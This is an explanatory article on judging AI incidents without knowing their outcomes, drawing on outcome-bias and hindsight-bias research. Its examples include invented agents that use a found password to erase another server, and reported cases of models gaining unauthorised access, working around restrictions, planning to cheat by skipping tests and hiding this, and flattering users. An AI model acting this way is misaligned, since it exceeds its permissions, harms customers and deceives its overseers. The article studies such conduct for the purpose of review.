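# Outcome-blind review of AI incidents and near misses

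## What outcome-blind review of AI incidents means

In outcome-blind review, the reviewer judges what a person or system did without knowing what resulted from it. The usual practice is informed review, in which the reviewer knows the outcome from the start. Staged disclosure falls between the two. The reviewer receives the facts in a fixed order and records a judgment before seeing each new part. Medicine, forensic science and scholarly publishing have all used some form of blind review. Whether it suits cases in which an AI system did something it should not have done is a newer question.

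A company runs two copies of the same AI agent, a language model that can issue commands on computers. Each copy is told to clear old test files from one machine and to stay on that machine. Each finds a settings file containing the password for a second server, and uses the password to send that server a command to erase its storage. Staff switched one of these servers off the week before, so the command times out. The other server is live, and the command deletes a customer's records. Neither agent had read anything that showed whether its server was in use, and neither checked.

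A reviewer who is rating the quality of the two steps should rate them the same. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information arriving only after a decision could not have improved it. The two agents had the same instructions and the same password, and they knew equally little about the server. Any advice that would have helped one of them, such as checking first or leaving the second machine alone, would have helped the other equally.

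Baron and Hershey describe two limits to their argument. It covers the quality of a decision but not how much punishment or liability should follow. For those, it can make sense to treat worse consequences more harshly. The argument also assumes that the reviewer knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. The invented pair was set up that way, but real records seldom include all of that information.

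Both cases in the invented pair have rough counterparts in real events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company described the real-world impact as "minimal". On the harmful side, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had destroyed a developer's work. The invented cases differ only in their outcomes, but these real ones differ in much more, so comparing them could not isolate how the outcome affects a reviewer.

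### Incidents, near misses and the reviews that follow them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either through luck, as with the dead server, or because of a safeguard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions of an incident and found that some include near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, puts near misses in a separate class called "AI hazards". Under that second approach, the deletion is an incident and the dead server is a hazard, although the agents did the same thing in both cases.

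A postmortem is a written account, made after an incident, of what happened, why, and what will change. Software companies developed the practice for outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large systems, lists common triggers for writing one, including any data loss and user-visible downtime beyond a set threshold. The deletion would meet the data-loss trigger. The dead server might meet none, though Google also counts a monitoring failure as a trigger and lets anyone with a stake in an event request a postmortem. Aviation has the same difficulty. SKYbrary's *Hindsight and Outcome Bias* (2022), an entry in an online air-safety reference, warns that an event's outcome may influence whether anyone reports it. Hiding outcomes from reviewers does not correct for this, because reviewers see only the cases that reach them.

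Reviews also follow deliberate tests. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under controlled conditions. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, and the red-team debrief is the review they hold afterwards. The target is often a simulation, so nobody is harmed, and the outcome that might sway a reviewer is whether the attack worked. The discussion after a simulated emergency in medical training is similar. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* describes the people who lead those discussions as particularly vulnerable to hindsight bias, because they run the same scenario repeatedly and know how it ends. A red-team lead running the same attack for the fortieth time is in much the same position.

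A test can also become an incident by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. With the correct settings, the same attempts would presumably have stayed inside the test, and a reviewer would have seen them as evaluation results.

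### Two different errors

Knowing the outcome can distort a review in two ways that are easily confused. Hindsight bias leads a reviewer who knows that an event happened to judge it more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads a reviewer to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the difference with a risky operation that kills the patient. An observer who now thinks the death was easy to foresee shows hindsight bias, while one who rates the decision to operate, or the surgeon's competence, lower because the patient died shows outcome bias.

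Made-up figures for the pair of agents show the difference. Suppose a careful reader of the log, stopping just before the command, would put the chance that the server held live data at 30 per cent. Hindsight bias leads a reviewer who knows about the lost records to read the same log and say 70 per cent, because the server's name now looks like an obvious warning. Another reviewer accepts 30 per cent in both cases but still calls the deletion reckless and the dead-server command merely untidy. This reviewer judged foreseeability correctly but let the outcome change the grade.

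The second reviewer's leniency matters as much as the first reviewer's harshness. A 30 per cent chance of wiping live data is serious whether or not the data turned out to be there, and a reviewer who relaxes because nothing broke will overlook a warning that came without any damage.

Researchers disagree about how hindsight bias and outcome bias are related. Baron and Hershey proposed that a bad outcome can lower people's rating of a decision directly, or indirectly by making the outcome seem more probable, which then lowers the rating. On their account, hindsight bias contributes to outcome bias. Blank and colleagues proposed that the two act separately, and tested the idea about two weeks after the 2012 London Olympics closed. They asked people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the decision to award them to London was. Perceived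 success and foreseeability were each associated with a better opinion of the decision, and the researchers found no sign that success affected that opinion through foreseeability. The study was correlational, and both samples on the whole thought the Games were a success, so it is weak evidence about how people judge a disaster.

The distinction still has a practical use. A company could protect its reviewers from hindsight by giving them a risk estimate written before the event, but a reviewer who accepted an estimate of 30 per cent could still grade the decision by its result. Withholding the outcome removes the source of both errors, as long as the reviewer does not guess it.

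Judging an incident by its outcome can hinder learning as well as fairness. In *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, a paper on medical error, Henriksen and Kaplan warn that investigations anchored to the outcome can miss the uncertainty that staff faced and the reasons their actions made sense at the time. In the agents' case, a reviewer who starts from the lost records may stop at the finding that the agent used a password it should not have used. It is more useful to ask why the agent treated a password in a settings file as permission, and the dead-server log is just as relevant to that question.

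### The judgments inside a review

"Was this bad?" combines several questions, and a reviewer needs to know the outcome to answer some of them. Much depends on the decision point, the moment when a person or model chose the action under review. In the pair, this is just before the agent sends the command.

| Judgment | In the invented pair | Possible without the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | What did the agent read and send, and what did the server do? | Up to and including the command, yes; after it, no |
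| Whether the conduct was sound, given what was known | Was it acceptable to send the command without checking? | Yes |
| What caused it | Why did the agent leave its own machine? Why did the records vanish? | The cause of the step, largely; the cause of the loss, no |
| How severe it was | What did the customer lose, and for how long? | No |
| What to change | Who should hold which passwords? Do backups work? | In part |

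The soundness of the conduct is the only question that belongs entirely to the blind stage. Even for that question, someone who knows the full story must cut the record off at the decision point and assemble the case packet, the edited record that the reviewer receives.

Severity is the clear exception, because a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't say how much harm an event did. The reviewer can still estimate how much harm the step could have caused and how likely that harm was. Perset and Aranda similarly define risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. The estimate should be the same for both agents. But it only measures risk, and a company that owes a customer an explanation or a regulator a report needs to know the actual loss.

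A blind reviewer can investigate only some of an incident's causes. The log up to the command may explain why the agent chose to use the password, and that explanation holds whether or not the records were lost. But the loss also has causes that come after the decision point, such as a failed backup, and an investigator can't look for those without knowing that the records were lost. The same limit applies to recommendations. A blind reviewer could propose removing stray passwords from settings files, which is the right repair in either case, but wouldn't know to recommend fixing the backup, because its failure was discovered only through the deletion. Outcome-blind review can therefore be only one stage of an investigation, followed by disclosure of the outcome and further work.

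### Whose conduct is under review

So far this section has judged only the agent, but somebody also left the password in the file, somebody approved an agent that could reach a second server, and no safeguard stopped the command. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such events into system factors (choices in training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted). Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but the paper treats them as arising from the other two.

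Several parties can share the fault for an incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a preliminary account of its own incidents that came to light that summer, Anthropic faulted its operational security and also its models, which had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also thought the test had contributed. The models were told they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

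Each party to an incident makes its decision at a different time and with different knowledge. Reviewers judge the agent by what its instructions and the files it had read contained when it issued the command. They judge the engineer who approved its access by what that engineer could have known about agents of this kind when granting it, perhaps weeks earlier. The agent's command is an outcome of that approval, so a packet that hides the outcome from someone reviewing the agent can still reveal an outcome to someone reviewing the engineer.

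Safeguards are a special case because a filter or a permission check makes no judgments. A reviewer asks whether the safeguard worked and whether its designers had good reason to rely on it. A dead server stopped the command, so no safeguard deserves credit. If a permission check had stopped it instead, a reviewer of the safeguard would need to know that, but a reviewer of the agent's conduct should not be told, because the block does not show whether the agent acted well.

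### Hiding the outcome, hiding names, withholding blame

To most people, blind review means hiding who did the work, which guards against a different distortion. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that some language models used to review scientific papers rated a paper lower when a statement disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) proposes hiding names from a language model that ranks or scores things, so that it works from the data supplied and not from associations it picked up in training. An incident reviewer might likewise be harder on a model than on a human contractor, or more lenient towards their own employer's model. Hiding the name would help with that, but the reviewer would still know what happened to the customer's records. Hiding the outcome, in turn, would not address bias about who did the work, so an organisation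 can adopt either kind of blinding or both.

Blameless review differs from outcome-blind review because the reviewers know the outcome. In a blameless postmortem, as Google describes it, the writers look for contributing causes without indicting any person or team, and assume that everyone meant well and acted rightly on the information they had. The purpose is to keep people reporting problems, which they stop doing if they expect punishment. Google's definition of a postmortem includes the impact of the incident, and the senior engineers who check a draft ask whether its impact assessment is complete. Slides from a 2022 engineering conference, published by the computing association USENIX, give ground rules for a "blame-aware" debrief. Under these rules, participants should remember that they now know how the decisions turned out, watch for hindsight bias, and be curious when they feel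 judgmental.

Blameless review withholds blame, but reviewers still know the outcome. It relies on them to discount what they know, which is difficult. Participants in Baron and Hershey's experiments who said that outcomes should not count let them count anyway. Blameless review also assumes that those involved acted in good faith and soundly on the information they had. That assumption is sensible for an engineer who may otherwise keep quiet, but it fits a model badly. Reviewers of an AI incident often need to find out whether the agent acted soundly on the information it had, so they cannot begin by assuming that it did.

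## When an outcome is evidence about the decision before it

Baron and Hershey's argument for ignoring outcomes assumes that the reviewer knows everything the decision-maker knew, but many reviewers know less. Baron and Hershey distinguish "joint information", which both the decision-maker and the judge have, "actor information", which only the decision-maker has, and "judge information", which only the judge has and which in their cases includes the outcome. When the record lacks some actor information, the outcome can be a clue to it. If a patient dies in surgery, that is some reason to suspect that the surgeon saw signs of danger and left them out of the notes. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle crashed can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly.

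### How far one outcome should move a reviewer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such a clue is worth. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

"Odds" here means the odds that a decision was careless. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the decision was careless, divided by its probability if the decision was careful. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

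Suppose a company's engineers approve 1,000 requests to give AI agents access to its servers. Twenty per cent of the approvals are careless. Harm follows 10 per cent of the careless approvals and 2 per cent of the careful ones.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless approvals | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Careful approvals | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| All approvals | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

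A reviewer who knows nothing about how an engineer reached an approval starts with a 20 per cent probability that it was careless, or odds of 1 to 4. Harm is five times as likely after a careless approval as after a careful one, so news of harm moves the odds to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56 per cent. If no harm followed, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 98, or about 0.92, and the probability of carelessness falls only to about 19 per cent.

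In this example, harm is evidence that an approval was careless, though 16 of the 36 harmful approvals were careful. The absence of harm is very weak evidence of care, because 180 of the 200 careless approvals also caused no harm.

A near miss is stronger evidence than an uneventful result, because something did go wrong. Suppose the harm in the example takes two steps. Agents send a destructive command after 20 per cent of careless approvals and 4 per cent of careful ones, and half of those commands reach a live server, so the overall rates of harm are still 10 and 2 per cent. If a command reaches a server that is switched off, the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 4, or five, and the probability of carelessness is 56 per cent, as it was for the disaster. The two outcomes are equally strong evidence of carelessness because the approval had no influence on which servers were switched off.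 A reviewer who treats the near miss as an ordinary harmless case will put the probability at 19 per cent. If a permission check had stopped the command, the answer could differ, because careful engineers may be more likely to set up such checks.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when this kind of inference is justified and criticised research on the practice for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", and that researchers can study how people use outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to do so. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of reasoning from "carelessness leads to harm" and "harm occurred" to "someone was careless". Harm can still make carelessness more probable, but how probable depends on how common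 carelessness was to begin with. If only 2 per cent of approvals were careless, harm would raise the probability of carelessness to about 9 per cent, and a reviewer who assumed it would usually be wrong.

### When the outcome adds nothing

The outcome adds no evidence about the decision when the reviewer already sees everything about the conduct that affects the result. More precisely, given the record, the outcome must be equally likely whether the decision was careless or careful, so that the likelihood ratio is 1.

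Suppose now that carelessness causes harm only when an engineer fails to check which servers the agent can reach. Careless engineers skip this check in half of their approvals and careful ones in a tenth of theirs. Harm follows 20 per cent of the approvals without a check and none of the others, so the overall rates of harm are again 10 and 2 per cent. A reviewer who finds no check in the record multiplies the odds that the engineer was careless by five and arrives at a probability of 56 per cent.

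The reviewer then learns that a customer lost data. Among approvals without a check, harm is equally likely for careless and careful engineers, so the probability that the engineer was careless should stay at 56 per cent. A reviewer who multiplies by five again counts the same evidence twice and reaches odds of 25 to 4, or 86 per cent. Harm is evidence of carelessness only because it makes a skipped check more likely, and the reviewer has already counted the skipped check.

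An outcome may still be evidence about the risk. Baron and Hershey compare drawing a card from a deck whose contents are unknown, which reveals a little about the deck, with drawing one from an ordinary deck, which reveals nothing. In the example, harm after an approval with a proper check would show that the check was less protective than the company believed. The company should take that into account in later approvals, but the harm would not make the earlier approval careless.

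### How close an agent's log comes

A full log of an AI agent can come closer to this condition than most records of human work. A surgeon's notes, for example, leave out much of what the surgeon saw and thought. A language model chooses each step based on its training and the material it has been given so far, and a developer can store all of that material. A complete log of the two agents that sent the same erase command would contain their instructions, the settings file and every reply from a machine. A reviewer with that log would learn nothing more about the agents' conduct from hearing which server was live.

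Outside reviewers rarely have such a log. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. A gap in the log can make the outcome informative again. Suppose the log omitted a message listing when each server had last responded. An agent that had read the message might have chosen the dead server because it was dead, so the harmless result would be modest evidence in the agent's favour.

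The log can also contain information the agent never had. Ezell and colleagues describe how faulty scaffolding, the code that passes information between a model and its tools, can keep error messages in a terminal from reaching the agent. A reviewer who reads the terminal's record would see those messages and might blame the agent for ignoring them.

A model's written reasoning is useful but not fully reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. The same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts can lead it to hide the behaviour. Baron and Hershey consider outcomes especially useful when decision-makers are motivated to deceive the people evaluating them, and a model that conceals its reasons presents a similar problem. Even then, an outcome helps only if it depends on what the model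 concealed, rather than on something unrelated, such as whether staff had switched off a server the week before.

A reviewer who has a complete log therefore hardly needs the outcome to judge a single step. The log is much less adequate for judging the people who trained the model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined. No log of a single conversation could have identified the cause, but results from many conversations would have been proper evidence.

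### What contract theory adds

Economists have a general rule, the informativeness principle, for when further evidence about someone's conduct is worth using. An employer often sees only an employee's results, which depend on luck as well as effort. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when additional information would improve a contract based on results alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) states that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it reveals something about what the person did beyond what the available signals already reveal, so even a noisy signal can be valuable.

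Holmström uses burglary insurance as an illustration. Householders can take precautions that make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible, because a break-in is evidence about their precautions, and cover the rest of the loss however large it is, because the amount adds no further evidence. The erase command is like the break-in, and the lost records are like the size of the loss. Baron and Hershey note that severe consequences can be a clue to negligence when it is hard to know what the actor knew. The two positions are compatible, because the size of a loss is informative whenever care affects it. An engineer who restricts an agent's permissions limits how much it can destroy, so the extent of the damage may be evidence about the engineer even when it isn't evidence about the agent.

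*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) says the principle is widely regarded as the most robust result in its field, and extends it to cases that Holmström's original proof did not cover. But the principle concerns incentives, and a review has a different purpose. In Holmström's model, the employer already knows what effort the contract will produce, and ties pay to results in order to produce that effort. This can justify a bonus that depends on results, but it gives a reviewer no reason to change a judgment about what happened.

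The theory also assumes that extra information can never do harm, because one can always ignore it (Duke University course slides, 2025). Reviewers may not be able to ignore an outcome, since laboratory experiments show that people give outcomes weight even when they already have all the relevant facts. In the first example, a reviewer who never hears about the harm stays at 20 per cent when the right answer is 56, an error of 36 points. One who hears about it and jumps to 95 per cent is wrong by 39. Hiding an informative outcome can therefore improve a judgment, but only if overreacting to the outcome would cause a larger error than not knowing it.

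### Moral luck

Some philosophers think that an outcome can affect how much blame a person deserves even when it reveals nothing new about the decision. The dispute is about "moral luck", a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in the 1970s. Nagel's *Moral Luck* describes a driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. The driver will feel to blame for a death if a child runs into the road and is killed, but will have little to regret if no child does, although the negligence is the same in both cases.

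Nagel's best argument that these are real moral judgments is that people can make them before they know the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have only been careless if not. Hindsight cannot explain that conditional judgment. But the idea that people are to blame only for what they control seems just as compelling to Nagel, so he treats the conflict as a paradox.

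Williams's essay, which The Information Philosopher reproduces, is about whether a choice can be justified before its result is known. In his example, an imagined Gauguin abandons his family to paint. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, and that no sensible rule could have justified it beforehand. Failing as a painter would show that the choice was wrong, while an injury on the way to Tahiti would only leave it unjustified. Williams also describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and who will rightly feel something that a bystander would not, including a wish to make amends.

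The opposing view holds that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. Its strongest argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets it out, is that outcomes only seem to matter because observers use them to guess at intentions. If observers knew that two would-be murderers had the same plan and resolve, they would have no reason to blame the successful one more. Experiments by Kneer and Machery support this explanation. People who compared two cases differing only in outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw just one case assigned more blame when the harm was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. Michael Moore defends moral luck by arguing that greater blameworthiness best explains why people feel more guilt and resentment when harm results.

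An outcome-blind first stage is useful whether or not outcomes affect blame. Nagel accepts that one kind of assessment is possible before the outcome, and a blind reviewer can make it. Another kind must wait for the outcome and, if his examples are sound, affects how much blame an engineer deserves. Michael Zimmerman holds instead that an engineer whose approval led to a loss is responsible for more things than a lucky colleague, but not to a greater degree.

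### The cases that ended well

The calculations above used rates that a company would have to discover. It cannot do so by reviewing only cases that ended badly, as is usual. Baron and Hershey observe that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. In the table, a company that investigates only harm sees 36 approvals, 20 of them careless. Without seeing the other 964, it cannot work out that carelessness made harm five times as likely.

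Reviewing only the approvals that led to harm can make harmless habits look dangerous. Suppose engineers spent less than a minute on 70 per cent of those approvals. Reviewers would need to compare that figure with the one for the other 964. If it was also 70 per cent, speed was not associated with harm. If it was 30 per cent, speed would be worth investigating.

Selection can also lead a reviewer to count the harm twice. Someone who has read only incident files will have found carelessness in 56 per cent of them, and may take that as the normal rate. If this reviewer then treats the harm in a new case as further evidence and multiplies the odds by five, the result is 86 per cent. This is too high because the 56 per cent already came from cases that all ended in harm.

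If only harmful cases go to review, hiding the outcome also doesn't work, because reviewers know that each case ended badly. The company has to add cases that ended well. A random hundred of the 964 would include about nineteen careless approvals that nobody had reason to examine. With an AI agent, investigators can also rerun the model from the decision point to estimate how often the same situation ends badly.

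## Laboratory experiments on knowing how things turned out

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome affects people's judgment by giving groups the same case with different endings. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a consistent difference between the groups' answers must come from the ending.

### How likely the event seemed

The classic experiments on hindsight bias appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. The passages covered a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two patients in psychotherapy. For each passage, the students divided 100 per cent among four possible endings according to how likely each had been.

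One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. Fischhoff gave each of these four groups a different ending, so three of the endings were false. Among English-speaking students, those given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those told the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3 per cent among students given no ending and 38.4 per cent among those told the Gurkhas had won.

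Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, reporting an ending made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds, and the increase was largest for unlikely endings.

Fischhoff accepted that some of this could be reasonable learning, because news of a Gurkha victory might teach a reader how badly the mountain climate had hurt the British. In a second experiment he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't known it. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't learned the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. An incident reviewer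 has much the same task of working out how a situation looked to somebody who didn't know what would follow.

The ending also changed which facts students considered important. The passage on the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew-speaking group, the average was 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had, and 4.28 among those given no ending. Someone who reads an agent's log after a deletion may similarly treat the server's name as the obvious clue and overlook lines that pointed the other way.

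People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, when the same people recalled their forecasts for events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An engineer who says after an incident that the risk was always obvious may likewise be sincere but wrong.

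*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes an experiment in which participants followed a sequence of events and estimated, as it unfolded, how likely a particular ending was. After learning the ending, they tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the pattern by which their confidence had grown, but placed each increase too early. A reviewer who makes this error with a log could think a warning came just before the decision point when it came just after, and then blame someone for ignoring it.

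Some researchers think hindsight bias is a by-product of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated the populations of countries. Learning the true figures for some countries improved their estimates for others, and hindsight bias appeared alongside the improvement. This fits Fischhoff's later account in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view of the world. That change may be an improvement, but it still makes an earlier decision harder to judge.

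### How good the decision seemed

Fischhoff's students judged probabilities, whereas Baron and Hershey tested whether a result would change people's opinion of a decision even when the probabilities were fixed. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70. The operation killed 8 per cent of patients, and his doctor decided to go ahead. Participants read either that the operation had succeeded or that the man had died, then rated the thinking behind the doctor's decision.

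Other cases involved medical tests and simple gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the gamble, so participants had no reason to suspect that he knew something they didn't.

| Decision under judgment | Participants | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor chooses the bypass | 20 students | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
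| Doctor omits an X-ray that was not worth doing | 41 students | −30 to 30 | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| Man takes the gamble over a sure $200 | 40 students | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |

Each participant in these studies saw both versions of a case, placed far apart in the questionnaire. Seeing both probably reduced the effect of knowing the outcome, since many participants in the first study said they had remembered an earlier rating and repeated it. In that study, participants rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of pairs, the failure higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest.

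Even results that never occurred affected the ratings. When the man took the safe $200, participants rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A blind case packet should therefore also leave out what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

In the fourth study, Baron and Hershey tried to rule out the remaining alternative explanations. They told 29 students that the doctor had no further information and did not perform the operation, and they excluded ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count. Even among the remaining students, a good result had small effects. It raised the average rating of the decision by 2.9 points on the 61-point scale and predictions of the doctor's future competence by 3.4 points out of 100.

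The fifth study paired the better decision with a loss and the worse one with a win. A fictional student drew cards for money, winning on red, first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black and then from an ordinary deck. A red card from the unknown deck was a reason to stay with it, and a black card was a reason to switch. The student always switched, so the student who lost the first draw had made the better choice. Yet among participants who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Among those who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

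Baron and Hershey could only partly explain the effect. In some cases, a death seemed to make the arguments against operating more prominent in people's minds. Some participants treated luck as a lasting trait of the doctor. Others relied on the often useful rule that bad results come from bad decisions, even though the cases were designed so that it could not apply.

### Pooled results and replications

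Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that hindsight bias is small to medium on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. They calculated that hindsight might change the decisions of as little as none of the population and at most 7 to 27 per cent, depending on the kind of outcome information and people's familiarity with the task.

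*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect, d, of 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. The other meta-analysis's correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are equal in size, so the two results are close. A later meta-analysis, *Age differences in hindsight bias*, covers only the effects of ageing.

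Neither average can be applied directly to incident reviews. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events and case histories. This suggests that the effect in reviews is smaller than the averages. But *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a thesis on courts, governments and other institutions, cites several studies in which the bias was stronger for bad outcomes than for good ones, and some in which it was stronger for surprising outcomes. Incident reviewers mostly see outcomes that are both bad and surprising. The averages may also be inflated, since 83 of the 95 studies in the later analysis were published and journals tend to favour positive results.

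Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have produced mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and found an average d of 0.60 among 890 participants. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on whether scientific findings seem obvious once people have heard them. The average d in that replication was 0.40 among 608 participants, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications.

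Seda and colleagues (2025), a Brazilian team, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*. They preregistered the study, fixing their methods and predictions before collecting data. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, and the effect across all their comparisons combined was small (d = 0.12). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but both studies also looked at depressive symptoms and may share the same data. One failed replication of this size does not outweigh the pooled evidence that the bias exists, but it is a good reason to doubt that every group of reviewers will show it to the same degree.

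The evidence for outcome bias has become stronger since 1988. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, as a real reviewer would. On the scale from −3 to 3, people rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77).

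These effects are large, but they come from a single story, and participants had to answer a question about the result correctly before they could give a rating, which may have made the result harder to disregard. Most participants also thought that the outcome should count. Among the 44 who did not, the effect was smaller but still substantial (d = 0.64, with a wide margin of error). As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither the original study nor the replication included people who never learned the result, so it is unclear how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them. An experiment on incident review would need such a group, because blind reviewers would not know the outcome either.

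### Lucky escapes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people see a near miss as a success or as a failure that luck prevented. Participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager about as favourably after a near miss as after a success, and more favourably than after a failure. Participants who knew of earlier near misses were also more willing to choose a risky option, because the danger seemed smaller to them.

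This is the wrong lesson, because the dead server prevented the harm and the decision-maker did not. If reviewers count the outcome as a success, the next engineer may approve similar access with more confidence.

Basketball coaches seem to do something similar. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price in which coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was so close that the result was almost uninformative and the winning coach had as much to learn as the losing one.

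### Remedies that leave the outcome visible

Blinding would be unnecessary if reviewers could know the outcome and correct for it. Researchers have tried several ways of helping people do so.

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and have the worst record. Fischhoff's instruction to answer as if the outcome were unknown reduced the average shift from 10.8 points to 9.2, about a seventh, and the reduction could have been due to chance. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the approach on a legal question in *Ex post ≠ ex ante* (1995), which asked participants about a city's decision whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Most of those who judged before any flood thought it too unlikely to justify the cost, while most of those who judged after one thought the city negligent for not paying. Instructions designed to counter hindsight made no significant difference.

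In *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review for people who run medical simulations, Motavalli and Nestel (2016) also report that knowing about hindsight bias has not been shown to reduce it. Gordon compares the bias to an optical illusion, which persists after the viewer understands it. The reminders in "blame-aware" debriefs therefore probably do little to correct participants' judgment, though they may affect the tone of the meeting.

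Having the reviewer explain how the same events could have ended differently has a better record. In the deleted-records case, the server might have been switched off, or a permission check might have refused the command. Roese and Vohs call this strategy effective, and Motavalli and Nestel describe it as the only one experiments have consistently supported. They add that people should stop at two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to think of a sixth may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

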